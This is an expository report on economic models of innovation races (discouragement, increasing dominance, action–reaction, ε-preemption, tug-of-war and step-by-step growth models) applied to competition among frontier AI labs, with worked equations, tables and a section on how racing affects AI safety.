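# Step-by-step innovation, leapfrogging and neck-and-neck competition among AI labs

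## How a firm's position in a race shapes its effort

In step-by-step innovation, a firm that trails its rival has to catch up before it can take the lead. Economists call it leapfrogging when the trailing firm can pass its rival in a single move. Since the early 1980s, they have built mathematical models of races in which firms make one advance after another. Most of these models describe how hard a firm tries when it is ahead, behind, or neck and neck. The models were first applied to patent races. The companies that build the most capable AI systems now compete in much the same way, and there is enough public data on their products and spending to test the models.

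Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the best available capability, and there are only a handful. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are usually at or near the top, with xAI, Meta and several Chinese companies some way behind. New models arrive weeks apart. *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, counts eight flagship models from Anthropic and six from OpenAI between the start of 2026 and 22 September, or one every 19 days across the two companies. Labs often release models at about the same time. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI announced that its own new model, Astra, would follow shortly, according to 第一财经's *Anthropic发新模型，OpenAI同日预告新品将安全优先* (2026). The same article carried a market report that Google was building a stronger coding model to close the gap with both.

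First place changes hands often. The Epoch Capabilities Index, computed by the research group Epoch AI, combines many test results into one score for each model. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's GPT-4 ranked first for about a year after March 2023, and that no later model has stayed there much longer than three months. The news site The Decoder counted 17 changes at the top since February 2024. By the measure in the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, models also remain only a few months among those that offer the best performance for the money, and the number of developers with such a model has risen from two to eight in three years.

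In these models, a *step* is one unit of technological advance, and a race consists of many steps. The *gap* is the number of steps between two firms or, in data, the difference in their measured capability. The firm ahead is the *leader* and the firm behind is the *follower*. When neither is ahead, they are *level*, or neck and neck. *Effort* is the money, computing power, staff or other resources a firm uses to win the next step.

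Gaps between real labs are less clear than those in economic models. Epoch AI scored GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released in April 2026, at 161.29 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, at 161.00. Each score has a margin of error of several points, so the two labs were effectively level. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 155.07, about six points lower, which is roughly how much OpenAI's score had risen since December 2025. Labs also have models they have not yet released, so outsiders may measure a different gap from the one that exists inside the labs. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes such a delay in a theory of AI competition.

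### Why effort follows the stake

A firm's *stake* in the next step is its value if it wins the step minus its value if it loses. This stake drives the firm's effort and depends on its position in the race.

Suppose two labs are competing to take the last step in a race, and finishing ahead is worth $10 billion to a lab, finishing level $5 billion, and finishing behind nothing. If the labs are level before the step, the one that takes it finishes ahead and the other finishes behind, so each has $10 billion at stake. If one lab is already ahead, it gets $10 billion if it takes the step and $5 billion if the follower does, so it has $5 billion at stake. The follower also has $5 billion at stake, because it gets $5 billion if it draws level and nothing otherwise.

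Effort buys a better chance of taking the step. Let each lab start with an even chance, and let it cost q²/400 billion dollars to shift q percentage points of that chance from the rival to itself, so that each further point costs more than the last. One point is worth a hundredth of the stake S. The lab keeps buying until the next point costs as much as it is worth, which happens when q/200 = S/100, or q = 2S. Level labs therefore buy 20 points each, for $1 billion each. A leader and a follower buy 10 points each, for $250 million each. Halving the stake has cut spending to a quarter. The exact ratio comes from the assumed cost curve, but any curve on which extra points get steadily dearer gives the same direction. (In both cases the purchases cancel, and the odds end up where they started.)

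The example can be extended by adding one step before that one. Entering the last step ahead is worth $7.25 billion, which is an even chance of $10 billion or $5 billion, minus the $250 million the lab will spend. Entering behind is worth $2.25 billion by the same calculation. Entering level is worth $4 billion, which is an even chance of $10 billion or nothing, minus $1 billion in spending. That is less than the midpoint of the other two values because a level lab spends $1 billion on the last step instead of $250 million.

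| Steps left | Position | Stake | Spending on the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Level | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| One | Ahead | $5 billion | $250 million |
| One | Behind | $5 billion | $250 million |
| Two | Level | $5 billion | $250 million |
| Two | Ahead | $3.25 billion | $106 million |
| Two | Behind | $1.75 billion | $31 million |

With two steps left, the leader spends more than three times as much as the follower. The leader can avoid a neck-and-neck fight by holding its lead, whereas the follower can gain only the chance to enter one. *A Theory of Rivalry* (Rasmusen, 1989) derives the same ranking for a wide family of cost curves. Level firms try hardest, and the leader tries harder than the follower except on the last step, where they try equally hard. Rasmusen abandoned the draft and noted in it that the proof for races longer than two rounds is flawed, so only the results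 for races of one or two rounds are reliable.

The peak in effort when labs are level depends largely on the assumption that a follower must draw level before it can lead. If a single step instead puts a lab ahead wherever it started, then with one step left every lab has the full $10 billion at stake, and position no longer affects effort. Rasmusen found this too, and also found that effort again peaks when firms are level if there is a mixture of small and large jumps. How far a lab can jump with a new AI model therefore affects how position shapes effort.

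In the example, each lab could also ignore its rival's spending on the current step, because a percentage point cost the same and brought the same gain whatever the rival was buying. Usually, though, a firm's best effort depends on what its rival does now and on what both will do later. Economists therefore look for an equilibrium. Each firm has a plan that lists an effort for every possible gap, and two plans form an equilibrium when each is the best reply to the other at every gap, including gaps the race may never reach.

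The last condition rules out bluffs. A firm might threaten to spend enormous sums for the rest of the race if its rival spends anything at all, and a rival that believed the threat might stay out. But if the rival did spend, carrying out the threat would hurt the firm that made it. Doing so is therefore not a best reply at that point, and the equilibrium excludes it.

Firms that base their effort only on the gap between them cannot reward restraint or punish a breach of it. Rasmusen points out that in a race without a last step, patient firms that remember past conduct could sustain many other patterns of effort, using long bursts of very high effort as punishment. Most of the classic race models leave out that possibility.

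### Four predictions and their signs

The pattern of effort depends on how much being level is worth. If level labs cut prices until little profit is left, being level might be worth $1 billion instead of $5 billion. With one step to go, the leader then has $9 billion at stake and the follower $1 billion. If level labs instead share the market comfortably and being level is worth $9 billion, the stakes are reversed. Much of the disagreement among race models comes from different assumptions of this sort, and it leaves four predictions to test against the evidence.

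Effort may be highest when firms are level and fall as a gap opens, most steeply for the follower. The follower tries less because a strong rival makes winning unlikely, which reduces the value of trying. This is called the discouragement effect. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, derived this pattern of effort for a race in which luck plays a part, and Harris and Vickers (1987) also found it in *Racing with Uncertainty*.

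Economists call it increasing dominance when the leader tries harder than the follower, so that the gap tends to grow. *The evolution of market structure when there is a sequence of innovations* (Vickers, 1986) contrasts this outcome with constant changes of leadership. Increasing dominance overlaps with discouragement, and some models produce both. But increasing dominance depends on the difference between the two firms' spending, rather than on how much each spends at a given gap, so a leader can slow down and still pull away if the follower slows down more.

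The follower may instead try harder than the leader, a pattern called action–reaction in which the lead tends to change hands. A firm with an inferior product can have a greater need for a new one. In *Innovation and Industry Evolution*, Reinganum reached a version of this result in which an incumbent holds a temporary monopoly until a more inventive challenger displaces it. The incumbent has less reason to hurry because replacing its old technology would end the income it already earns from it.

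In the most extreme case, called ε-preemption after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a very small quantity, a tiny head start makes the rival give up at once. This happens when research involves no luck and the step goes to whichever firm tries harder, because a follower that knows the leader will outspend it has no reason to spend anything. In Vickers's account, whether a firm is far enough ahead depends on the size of its lead and on how much each firm values the prize, how patient it is and how efficient its research is.

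Followers give up less abruptly when they can take risks. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) models a contest in which two players choose between steady progress and a risky move. The follower takes the risky move however low its average return, and drops out only once the gap is substantial. The gap it will tolerate shrinks to nothing as the risk in that move does, and the contest returns to ε-preemption.

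Each prediction would leave different marks on the record of the AI labs.

| Prediction | Spending | Gap | Lead changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort peaks when level | Highest among level labs; falls as a gap opens, most of all for the follower | Level spells are short; a gap, once open, tends to last | Likely only while labs are close |
| Increasing dominance | The leader outspends the follower | Tends to grow from step to step | Ever rarer |
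| Action–reaction | The follower outspends the leader; a lab that takes the lead eases off | Opens and closes again | Frequent, with the lead passing from lab to lab |
| ε-preemption | The follower stops almost at once; the leader slows to a monopolist's pace | Tiny when the rival quits | None after the first clear lead |

Lead changes are the easiest of these signs to count, but probably also the easiest to misread. A lab often overtakes its own previous model, but only lead changes between labs bear on the rivalry. Two level labs will also swap first place through luck or noise in the index, even if neither is reacting to the other. Many lead changes are therefore consistent with action–reaction, but they don't establish it unless followers also spend more than leaders. Spending is best compared between labs at the same date, because an influx of money into the whole industry would raise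 every lab's budget whatever its position. Most of the theoretical models also have only two firms, whereas a real lab can be level with one rival and well behind another.

### Why the answer matters for safety

Effort moves the frontier forward, so it also determines how long anyone has to study one system before a stronger one replaces it. If effort peaks when labs are level, close rivals are under the most pressure to hurry, while a lab with a comfortable lead has room to slow down. Under action–reaction, the pressure is on whichever lab is behind. Under increasing dominance, the leader pushes harder, and a follower's restraint would do little to slow the frontier.

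Anthropic and OpenAI are currently the closest rivals. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post from late November, gives each a model score of 174 and calls the frontier "a two-horse race". Murgia (2026), in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames the rift between the two companies for a race towards ever more powerful models. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that labs slow capability work to give safety research time to catch up, and the heads of several rival labs voiced support. But each firm may expect a rival to press ahead if it slows down, as Fudenberg and Koh note. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) attributes the same objection to people inside the industry, who fear losing their commercial lead.

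In the model of *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's, but both firms share the risk of disaster. A loss that both labs would suffer whichever of them took the next step cancels when the value of losing is subtracted from the value of winning, so the danger does little to shrink the stake. The danger can still restrain a lab, because more effort brings the dangerous step sooner, but it gives the lab no reason to prefer that its rival take the step.

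But firms aren't necessarily most careless at the gap where they hurry most. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps but raised their own risk of a setback. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead. This finding came from an exploratory analysis after the preregistered hypotheses had failed, and the effect of position was statistically significant in one full version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). A rival's unsafe choice in the previous round predicted unsafe choices much more consistently. The experiment is weak evidence about real labs, but it leaves open the possibility that the lab falling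 behind is the one most tempted to cut corners.

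## Races in many stages and the tug-of-war model

The most extreme of the four predictions is ε-preemption, in which the follower gives up at even the smallest gap. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found this in a two-player race to a finishing line. In the version Vickers sets out, the players take turns, moving costs money, chance plays no part, and each player sees everything the other does. The winner often acts just as it would if racing alone. If the players start close together, whoever moves first jumps far enough ahead to make the other quit, and then finishes at its own pace.

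A player that values the prize much more than its rival does can be behind and still make the rival quit. Vickers also considers a race in which one player cares only that the other doesn't win, as a monopolist might when a newcomer is chasing a patent. This defensive aim gives the player an advantage that can let it deter a rival that is closer to the finish line, better at research and keener on the prize.

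### Why luck alone doesn't keep the follower in

In 1983, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that ε-preemption can happen even when discovery is random. In their first model, a firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment, μ, rises with the total time it has spent on research. Research costs c per unit of time and the discovery is worth V, so a firm's expected profit per unit of time is μV − c. This is negative at first and positive once the firm has enough experience. One firm could make money on its own, but if two firms stayed to the end, both would lose money.

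If one firm starts slightly earlier, it always has the better chance of making the discovery, because both firms gain experience at the same speed. Eventually it has enough experience to break even by staying to the end, even if its rival stays too. The late starter has less experience at that date and would lose money by staying, so it quits. Just before that date, both firms can see that the late starter is about to quit, so it has no reason to keep spending until then. The same reasoning applies to the moment before that, and so on back to the start. The late starter therefore never enters, even if its chance of making the discovery would be almost as good as its rival's, because it has no hope of becoming the favourite.

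Splitting the research into two steps can provide that hope. If the firms must make a preliminary invention before they can work on the final one, the follower may get lucky, complete the first step before the leader does and leapfrog it. Suppose a firm on the second step makes the final discovery at a constant rate θ, pays c₂ per unit of time and discounts the future at rate r. Being on that step alone is then worth (θV − c₂)/(r + θ), while being there with a rival is worth only (θV − c₂)/(r + 2θ). A follower may pay for a chance at the larger sum even when it couldn't profit from a race that both firms were sure to finish. Depending on the costs and probabilities, it quits at once, keeps trying until a fixed date, or keeps trying for as long as the leader hasn't completed the first step early.

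Secrecy can have a similar effect. In another model by Fudenberg and colleagues, discovery is certain once a firm has done enough work, but each firm learns only at the end of a period what its rival did during it. In each period, a firm can do no work, one unit, or two units at more than twice the cost of one. If the follower is two or more units behind, it quits and the leader slows to one unit per period. If the firms are level and not too far from the end, both do two units. If the gap is one unit, each firm randomizes how much work it does so that its rival can't predict it.

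Suppose the leader needs one more unit and the follower needs two. The prize is 10, one unit of work costs 0.5, and two units cost 2. If the leader were sure to go slowly, the follower would do two units and tie, winning half the time. If the leader were sure to go fast, the follower would quit, but then the leader wouldn't need to hurry. In equilibrium the leader goes slowly 40% of the time, so the follower wins 0.4 × 5 = 2 on average by trying to catch up, which equals the cost of the two units. The follower quits 70% of the time, so the leader's expected profit is 8 at either speed.

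Fudenberg and colleagues found that as the delay in seeing a rival's work approaches zero, the follower again quits at the smallest gap. An AI lab that trains a model for months before announcing it creates such a delay, which should make its rivals slower to give up or relax.

Firms in these models can choose only whether to continue or which of a few speeds to go at. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, studied how much effort two firms make in a race with two steps and random discovery. The leader does more research than the follower, and both firms increase their efforts if the follower catches up. The leader also invests more in the two-step race in *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, where the follower is more likely to choose the riskier line of research.

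### The tug-of-war

In 1987, Harris and Vickers found the same pattern in a tug-of-war, a race that ends when one firm is a fixed number of steps ahead. Only the gap matters in such a race, so a firm that has taken seven steps to its rival's five is in the same position as one that has taken two steps to its rival's none. Vickers had already fully solved a version of this race.

Let n be the number of steps by which a firm leads, so that n is negative for a follower. The first firm to lead by N steps wins a prize V, and the loser gets nothing. A firm that makes effort x completes steps at an average rate of x per unit of time, and pays ½x² per unit of time. Its rival makes effort y. Write W(n) for the value of leading by n steps. Then

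W(n) = the largest value, over all x, of [x·W(n+1) + y·W(n−1) − ½x²] / (x + y),

with W(N) = V and W(−N) = 0. The firm takes the next step with probability x/(x + y), and the wait for that step lasts 1/(x + y) on average, which is why the running cost is divided by the same sum.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best effort, x(n) = W(n+1) − W(n). More effort brings the firm's next step sooner, so the firm compares its value after that step with its value now. Putting this back into the equation for W(n) gives

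½x(n)² = x(−n)·x(n−1),

where x(−n) is the rival's effort, since the rival faces the same gap with the opposite sign. Replacing n with 1 − n leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so x(n) = x(1−n). A firm that is one step ahead therefore tries exactly as hard as a level firm. Beyond that, effort falls ever more steeply, following x(n) = x(0)/2^(n(n−1)/2).

| Gap | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader's chance of taking the next step |
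|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| One step | 1 | 1/2 | 67% |
| Two steps | 1/2 | 1/8 | 80% |
| Three steps | 1/8 | 1/64 | 89% |

The table measures effort relative to x(0), the effort of a firm level with its rival. That effort is 0.381V if a two-step lead wins and approaches 0.305V as the required lead grows. The leader's advantage in effort doubles with every step, even though both firms are slowing down. The leader slows down so much partly because the firms in Vickers's model are infinitely patient, and a patient firm with no rival would have no reason to hurry. An AI lab with customers waiting and investors to repay would presumably slow down less.

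*Racing Under Uncertainty* extends the tug-of-war to firms of unequal ability that advance continuously, and finds a similar discouragement effect in some cases.

Most patent races have a finishing line instead. In Harris and Vickers's second model, the race therefore depends on each firm's own position as well as the gap between them. They found that the leader outspends the follower, and that efforts rise as the gap closes, only under certain conditions. Vickers calculated the efforts, shown here as shares of the prize, for a version where the first firm to complete three steps wins.

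| Steps the firm has left | Rival has one left | Rival has two left | Rival has three left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.667 | 0.378 | 0.170 |
| Two | 0.250 | 0.359 | 0.308 |
| Three | 0.069 | 0.190 | 0.299 |

The leader makes more effort than the follower at every gap in the table. Both firms try harder when the follower catches up by a step, but they also try harder when they are closer to the end. Two firms that each have three steps left make a combined effort of 0.598, less than the 0.628 made when one firm has one step left and the other has two. Comparing effort at different gaps is therefore misleading unless the races are at about the same distance from the end. The problem is worse for AI labs, because nobody knows where the finishing line is or whether there is one.

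### A tug-of-war worked through

A race that ends when one firm leads by two steps is short enough to solve by hand. The calculation below is this report's own. The winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and neither firm discounts the future. Each firm's chance of taking a step equals its share of the total effort on that step, and a unit of effort costs one unit of money.

Consider a single step first. Let A be one firm's stake and B the other's, and let x and y be their efforts. The first firm chooses x to maximize A·x/(x + y) − x, which requires A·y/(x + y)² = 1. For its rival the condition is B·x/(x + y)² = 1. Dividing one condition by the other gives x/y = A/B, so the firms' efforts are in the same ratio as their stakes. Solving for the amounts gives

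x = A²B/(A + B)² and y = AB²/(A + B)².

The first firm wins the step with probability A/(A + B). Net of effort, it is better off by A³/(A + B)² than if it had conceded the step.

Now let v be the value of being level. A leader that is one step ahead gets 1 if it takes the next step and v if it doesn't, so its stake is 1 − v. The follower gets v if it takes the step and 0 if it doesn't, so its stake is v. The two stakes add up to 1, which makes the formulas simple:

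- The leader's effort is v(1 − v)², and its position is worth a = v + (1 − v)³.
- The follower's effort is v²(1 − v), and its position is worth b = v³.

If the firms are level, each has a stake of a − b. The formulas give an effort of (a − b)/4 for each firm and a value of v = b + (a − b)/4, or 4v = a + 3b. Substituting for a and b gives

4v = v + (1 − v)³ + 3v³.

Since (1 − v)³ = 1 − 3v + 3v² − v³, the right-hand side is 1 − 2v + 3v² + 2v³, and collecting terms gives

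2v³ + 3v² − 6v + 1 = 0.

This factors into (v − 1)(2v² + 5v − 1) = 0. The root v = 1 is impossible, because two level firms can't both expect to get the whole prize. The only other positive root is v = (√33 − 5)/4, or about 0.186.

| Position | Value | Stake | Effort | Chance of taking the step | Chance of winning the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 0.186 | 0.719 | 0.180 | 50% | 50% |
| One step ahead | 0.725 | 0.814 | 0.123 | 81% | 91% |
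| One step behind | 0.006 | 0.186 | 0.028 | 19% | 9% |

Once a gap opens, total effort on the next step falls from 0.359 to 0.151. The follower's effort falls by 84% and the leader's by 31%. The leader eases off even though it has more at stake, because it needs less effort to beat a rival that is hardly trying. In Vickers's version, the leader doesn't ease off until it is two steps ahead, so how a leader with a small lead behaves depends on details of the contest. The follower's effort drops sharply in both versions.

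### Where the discouragement comes from

A follower one step behind has a 9.3% chance of winning a prize worth 1, but it spends an average of 0.087 trying to win, so its position is worth almost nothing. It has to win several costly contests in a row before it gains anything, whereas the leader can finish the race by winning one.

A follower one step behind therefore stands to gain only v, the value of being level. The harder firms compete when level, the lower v is, and the less a follower will spend to catch up.

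*Equilibrium and Efficiency in the Tug-of-War* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2006) studies an extreme case in which the firm that spends more on a step always wins it. A rival could narrowly outspend any predictable effort, so firms that fight have to randomize. If the firms are equally strong and start level, each picks an effort at random between zero and the full value of winning that step. On average each spends half of that value, so together they use up the whole gain. Being level is then worth nothing, so a firm that has fallen behind has no reason to catch up. The firm that loses the first step therefore never spends again, and its rival wins the race unopposed.

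If one firm is stronger or values the prize more, the firms exert effort only at no more than two neighbouring positions, which Konrad and Kovenock call tipping states. At these positions, the weaker firm's head start roughly offsets the other firm's strength. If the race begins anywhere else, neither firm exerts any effort. As the firms become more patient, distance matters less relative to strength, until the stronger firm wins without effort from every position except the one next to defeat.

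Rivals who rarely fight may therefore be as hostile as rivals who fight constantly, and may hold back because both know how a fight would end. Heavy spending by a lab that is clearly behind would count against this form of the model, unless the lab has something to gain before it catches up.

### What weakens it

The table below repeats this report's tug-of-war calculation with three changes to the assumptions, made one at a time, to see what keeps a follower competing. The last column measures discouragement by giving a follower's effort when one step behind as a share of its effort when level.

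| Version | Effort when level | Leader's effort, one step ahead | Follower's effort, one step behind | Follower's effort relative to level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.180 | 0.123 | 0.028 | 16% |
| Prize of 0.1 for every step | 0.194 | 0.171 | 0.061 | 32% |
| More randomness | 0.070 | 0.085 | 0.034 | 49% |
| Prize of 0.25 for the loser | 0.135 | 0.092 | 0.021 | 16% |

A prize for each step goes straight to the source of the problem, because the follower now gains something before it has caught up. A prize of just 0.1 more than doubles its effort, while the effort of level firms rises by only 8%. AI labs probably do earn prizes of this kind, since a better model can bring in customers even if it isn't the best one available. (Step-by-step growth models go further and pay profits at every gap.)

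In the version with more randomness, each firm's chance of taking a step depends on the square root of its effort, so a firm that puts in four times as much effort as its rival is only twice as likely to win the step. Firms that are level put in less effort than in the less random version, which makes being level more valuable. The follower is also more likely to catch up, as its chance of taking the next step rises from 19% to 39%. A firm now tries harder when it is one step ahead than when it is level, although the two firms' total effort is still highest when they are level.

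Karagözoğlu, Sağlam and Turan (2020), in *Tullock Brings Perseverance and Suspense to Tug-of-War*, proved similar results for a tug-of-war of any length. They too made a firm's chance of taking a step equal to its share of the total effort, but assumed that each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. The follower never gives up, so the lead can always change hands. Their equations imply that the leader puts in about 1.6 times as much effort as the follower when one step ahead, and 2.5 times as much when two steps ahead. These ratios don't depend on how large a lead is needed to win. The paper presents the model partly as a better description of real contests, including laboratory ones, in which losers of an early round keep spending.

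How much luck matters also depends on the size of the steps. Vickers considers a race that ends when one firm leads by a given distance, and divides that distance into ever smaller steps. As the steps shrink, effort at any given gap between the firms falls towards zero, so the outcome moves back towards ε-preemption. If this carries over to AI, a lab that is behind has more reason to keep trying when progress comes in a few unpredictable jumps than in many small improvements.

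Firms can also add chance to the race by choosing risky projects. The follower has the most obvious reason to gamble, but in Liu's contest the leader sometimes gambles too, when the follower is close to quitting and the risky project has a somewhat higher average return than the safe one. A success would then end the race, and a failure would probably leave the leader still ahead.

If the loser receives a prize of 0.25 whatever it does, only the remaining 0.75 depends on winning. Every effort in the example then falls by a quarter, and the follower is just as discouraged as before. In Karagözoğlu and colleagues' model, too, a smaller difference between the two prizes lowers effort at every gap but leaves the ratio of the leader's effort to the follower's unchanged. A prize that went only to firms still in the race would give a follower a reason not to quit. In Liu's contest, where a firm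 can drop out for good, an organizer with a small budget should give the whole prize to the winner, but one with a larger budget should keep some for the loser.

A penalty for losing changes the pattern more. Konrad and Kovenock describe earlier work by McAfee in which the loser of the tug-of-war incurs such a penalty. An impatient firm would rather incur it later, so it tries to delay defeat even when it has no real prospect of winning. Effort then rises as one side nears defeat. A lab that expected to collapse if it fell too far behind might behave this way, and its spending would look like an attempt to regain the lead.

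Accumulated knowledge can reverse the ranking altogether. In most of the models with random discovery, a firm's past work on its current step has no effect on its chance of completing that step today. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, dropped this assumption. A firm that does research at rate u builds up a stock of knowledge z, part of which may be forgotten over time. Its chance of making the discovery, per unit of time, is

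h = λu + γz^ψ,

where λ measures how much current research helps, γ how much past research helps, and ψ whether knowledge has rising or falling returns. If research at rate u costs u^η/η, the firm's best effort is

u = [λ(V − W) + W′]^(1/(η−1)).

Here V is the prize, W is the value of the firm's current position, and W′ is the amount by which a little more knowledge would raise that value. A firm that already knows a lot has a high W, so it would gain less by winning immediately. It can cut back on new research and rely partly on its past research.

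As the race goes on, the follower eventually works harder than the leader, which is the action–reaction pattern. Doraszelski found one exception, in which the follower may work less than the leader early in the race if knowledge has rising returns. Total spending need not be highest when the firms are level. The equations have no general solution, so these results come from numerical examples.

Two features of this model help the follower. First, the formula for h adds past and current research together, so knowledge doesn't make new research more productive. If an AI lab's existing code, data and expertise make each new experiment more useful, the leader has a reason to spend more that Doraszelski's leader doesn't have. Second, the race ends with a single discovery, so the follower can win the whole prize by making it first. In a tug-of-war, the follower gives up because it would have to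 catch up and then fight again from a level position.

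## Step-by-step growth models and the urge to escape competition

Step-by-step growth models keep this obstacle, but the two firms go on innovating forever. At every moment, each earns a profit that depends on the gap between them. A follower that catches up can start earning more at once, even if it never takes the lead, and a leader that loses its advantage can win it back.

Economists designed these models to explain growth in a whole economy, represented as a huge number of two-firm industries. At any moment, the two firms are level in some industries, and in the rest one leads. Growth depends on how hard firms try to innovate in each state and on the share of industries in that state. For a single pair of AI labs, the share of industries that are level corresponds to the share of time the labs spend level.

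In most earlier models of growth through innovation, outsiders did all the innovating. An outsider earns nothing until it succeeds and replaces the incumbent. Tougher competition lowers the profit it would then earn, so it tries less hard to innovate and growth slows. Economists associate this argument with Joseph Schumpeter. But most innovation comes from firms that already earn profits, and their incentive to innovate depends on how much more they would earn by doing so. If competition reduces a firm's profit before innovating by more than its profit after, the firm has more reason to innovate.

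Aghion, Harris and Vickers (1997), in *Competition and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, put this idea into a small example in which no firm could get more than one step ahead. They found that tougher competition, easier imitation or both may speed up growth. With Howitt, they dropped the one-step limit in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (2001), and measured competition by how readily customers switch between the two firms' products. That version has no general closed-form solution, so its results come from approximations and numerical examples. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, restored the limit to explain why innovation among UK companies first rose and then fell as competition increased (an inverted U).

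### The simple model

In the 2005 model, a leader earns a profit of π₁ per unit of time and a follower earns nothing. Level firms earn (1 − Δ)π₁ each, where Δ measures how tough competition is. If level firms collude perfectly, each earns half of what a leader would, and Δ is 0.5. If they undercut each other until the price equals the cost of production, they earn nothing and Δ is 1.

As in Vickers's tug-of-war, effort n produces steps at an average rate of n and costs n²/2. A follower can also catch up without doing any research by copying the leader, which happens at rate h, the imitation rate. Leaders make no effort.

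Let V₁, V₀ and V₋₁ be the values of leading, being level and following, and let n₀ and n₋₁ be the efforts of a level firm and a follower. With an interest rate of r, the values satisfy

rV₁ = π₁ − (n₋₁ + h)(V₁ − V₀),

rV₀ = (1 − Δ)π₁ + n₀(V₁ − V₀) − n₀(V₀ − V₋₁) − n₀²/2,

rV₋₁ = (n₋₁ + h)(V₀ − V₋₁) − n₋₁²/2.

Each line sets the return on a firm's value equal to its current profit, plus the expected gains and minus the expected losses from the next step, minus its research costs. In the second line, n₀ appears once for the firm's own progress and once for its rival's, because level firms put equal effort into research.

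The best effort again equals the value a firm would gain by taking the step, so n₀ = V₁ − V₀ and n₋₁ = V₀ − V₋₁. Now let the interest rate be practically zero. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

½n₀² + hn₀ = Δπ₁.

The follower's effort has dropped out, because it reduces the value of leading and the value of being level by the same amount. Subtracting the third equation from the second gives

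½n₋₁² + (h + n₀)n₋₁ = (1 − Δ)π₁ + ½n₀².

Both are ordinary quadratic equations, and their positive solutions are

n₀ = −h + √(h² + 2Δπ₁),

n₋₁ = −(h + n₀) + √(h² + n₀² + 2π₁).

The right-hand side of the follower's equation has two parts. The first, (1 − Δ)π₁, is the profit the follower would earn once level. The second, ½n₀², comes from the chance to then take the lead. A follower therefore keeps trying to catch up even when Δ is 1 and drawing level brings no profit in itself.

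The cost function, n²/2, also keeps followers investing. The first small amount of effort costs almost nothing, so a firm with anything to gain will always make some. The model therefore rules out ε-preemption by assumption, so its followers' persistence is not evidence that real followers persist.

### What tougher competition does

Setting π₁ = 1 and h = 0.1 gives the following results.

| Competition (Δ) | Level firm's effort | Follower's effort | Share of industries that are level | Total innovation |
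|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 30% | 1.09 |
| 0.8 | 1.17 | 0.57 | 22% | 1.04 |
| 1 | 1.32 | 0.52 | 19% | 1.00 |

As Δ rises from 0.5 to 1, a level firm raises its effort by 46%. This is the escape-competition effect. A leader still earns 1, but a level firm now earns nothing instead of 0.5, so it gains more by getting ahead of its rival. Level firms try harder even though a firm's average profit over time, after research costs, falls from 0.30 to 0.19.

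The same change cuts a follower's effort by 24%, which is the Schumpeterian effect. Drawing level used to earn the follower a profit of 0.5, and now it only lets the follower compete for the lead. A follower one step behind still makes 39% as much effort as a level firm, compared with 16% in the worked tug-of-war. The comparison is rough because the two models have different cost curves, but a follower in the tug-of-war also has to win two more steps after drawing level before it earns anything.

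Total innovation in the table includes steps by followers as well as by level firms. The cycle that each industry goes through explains why it falls. The industry starts level and stays level for 1/(2n₀) units of time on average, since two firms are trying to break away. One firm then leads for 1/(n₋₁ + h) units of time on average, until the follower catches up. Each cycle contains two steps, one that opens the gap and one that closes it, and only the first moves the frontier.

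Raising Δ from 0.5 to 1 shortens each spell in which the firms are level from 0.55 to 0.38 units of time, but lengthens each spell with a leader from 1.29 to 1.62. The whole cycle takes 2.00 units instead of 1.84, so steps come more slowly. Total innovation would have risen from 1.09 to 1.20 if only the level firms had changed their effort, and fallen to 0.92 if only the followers had.

Tougher competition moves industries out of the level state, where competition encourages research, and into the unlevel state, where it discourages research. Economists call this shift the composition effect. As more industries become unlevel, the Schumpeterian effect matters more. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues use this to explain the inverted U. When competition is weak, level firms have little reason to break away, so industries stay level for long periods and more competition speeds up innovation. When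 competition is already tough, industries spend most of their time in the unlevel state, where more competition further discourages the follower and delays its catching up.

The table shows only the falling half of that curve. With π₁ = 1, the whole inverted U appears only if the imitation rate h is between about 0.195 and 0.66. At h = 0.5, for example, total innovation rises from 1.108 at Δ = 0.5 to 1.155 at Δ = 0.8, then falls to 1.146 at Δ = 1.

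The formulas imply that tougher competition raises total innovation as long as more than a third of industries are level, and lowers it once fewer than a third are. At h = 0.1, only 30% are level even when level firms collude perfectly, so tougher competition lowers innovation from the start. If h is above 0.66, more than a third are level however tough competition gets, so tougher competition always raises innovation.

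If two AI labs behaved like this, a price war would speed up progress as long as they were level more than a third of the time. If one of them usually led, the price war would slow progress, because the follower would have less to gain from catching up. The average gap between the labs would widen in both cases.

### A little imitation and a lot of it

A higher imitation rate also has two opposing effects on innovation. Leads don't last as long, so level firms gain less from taking one and put less effort into innovating. But followers catch up sooner, so more industries are level, with two firms pushing the frontier forward. In the next table, Δ stays at 0.5 and π₁ at 1, and only the imitation rate changes.

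| Imitation rate (h) | Level firm's effort | Follower's effort | Share of industries that are level | Total innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 27% | 1.07 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 41% | 1.11 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 62% | 1.03 |
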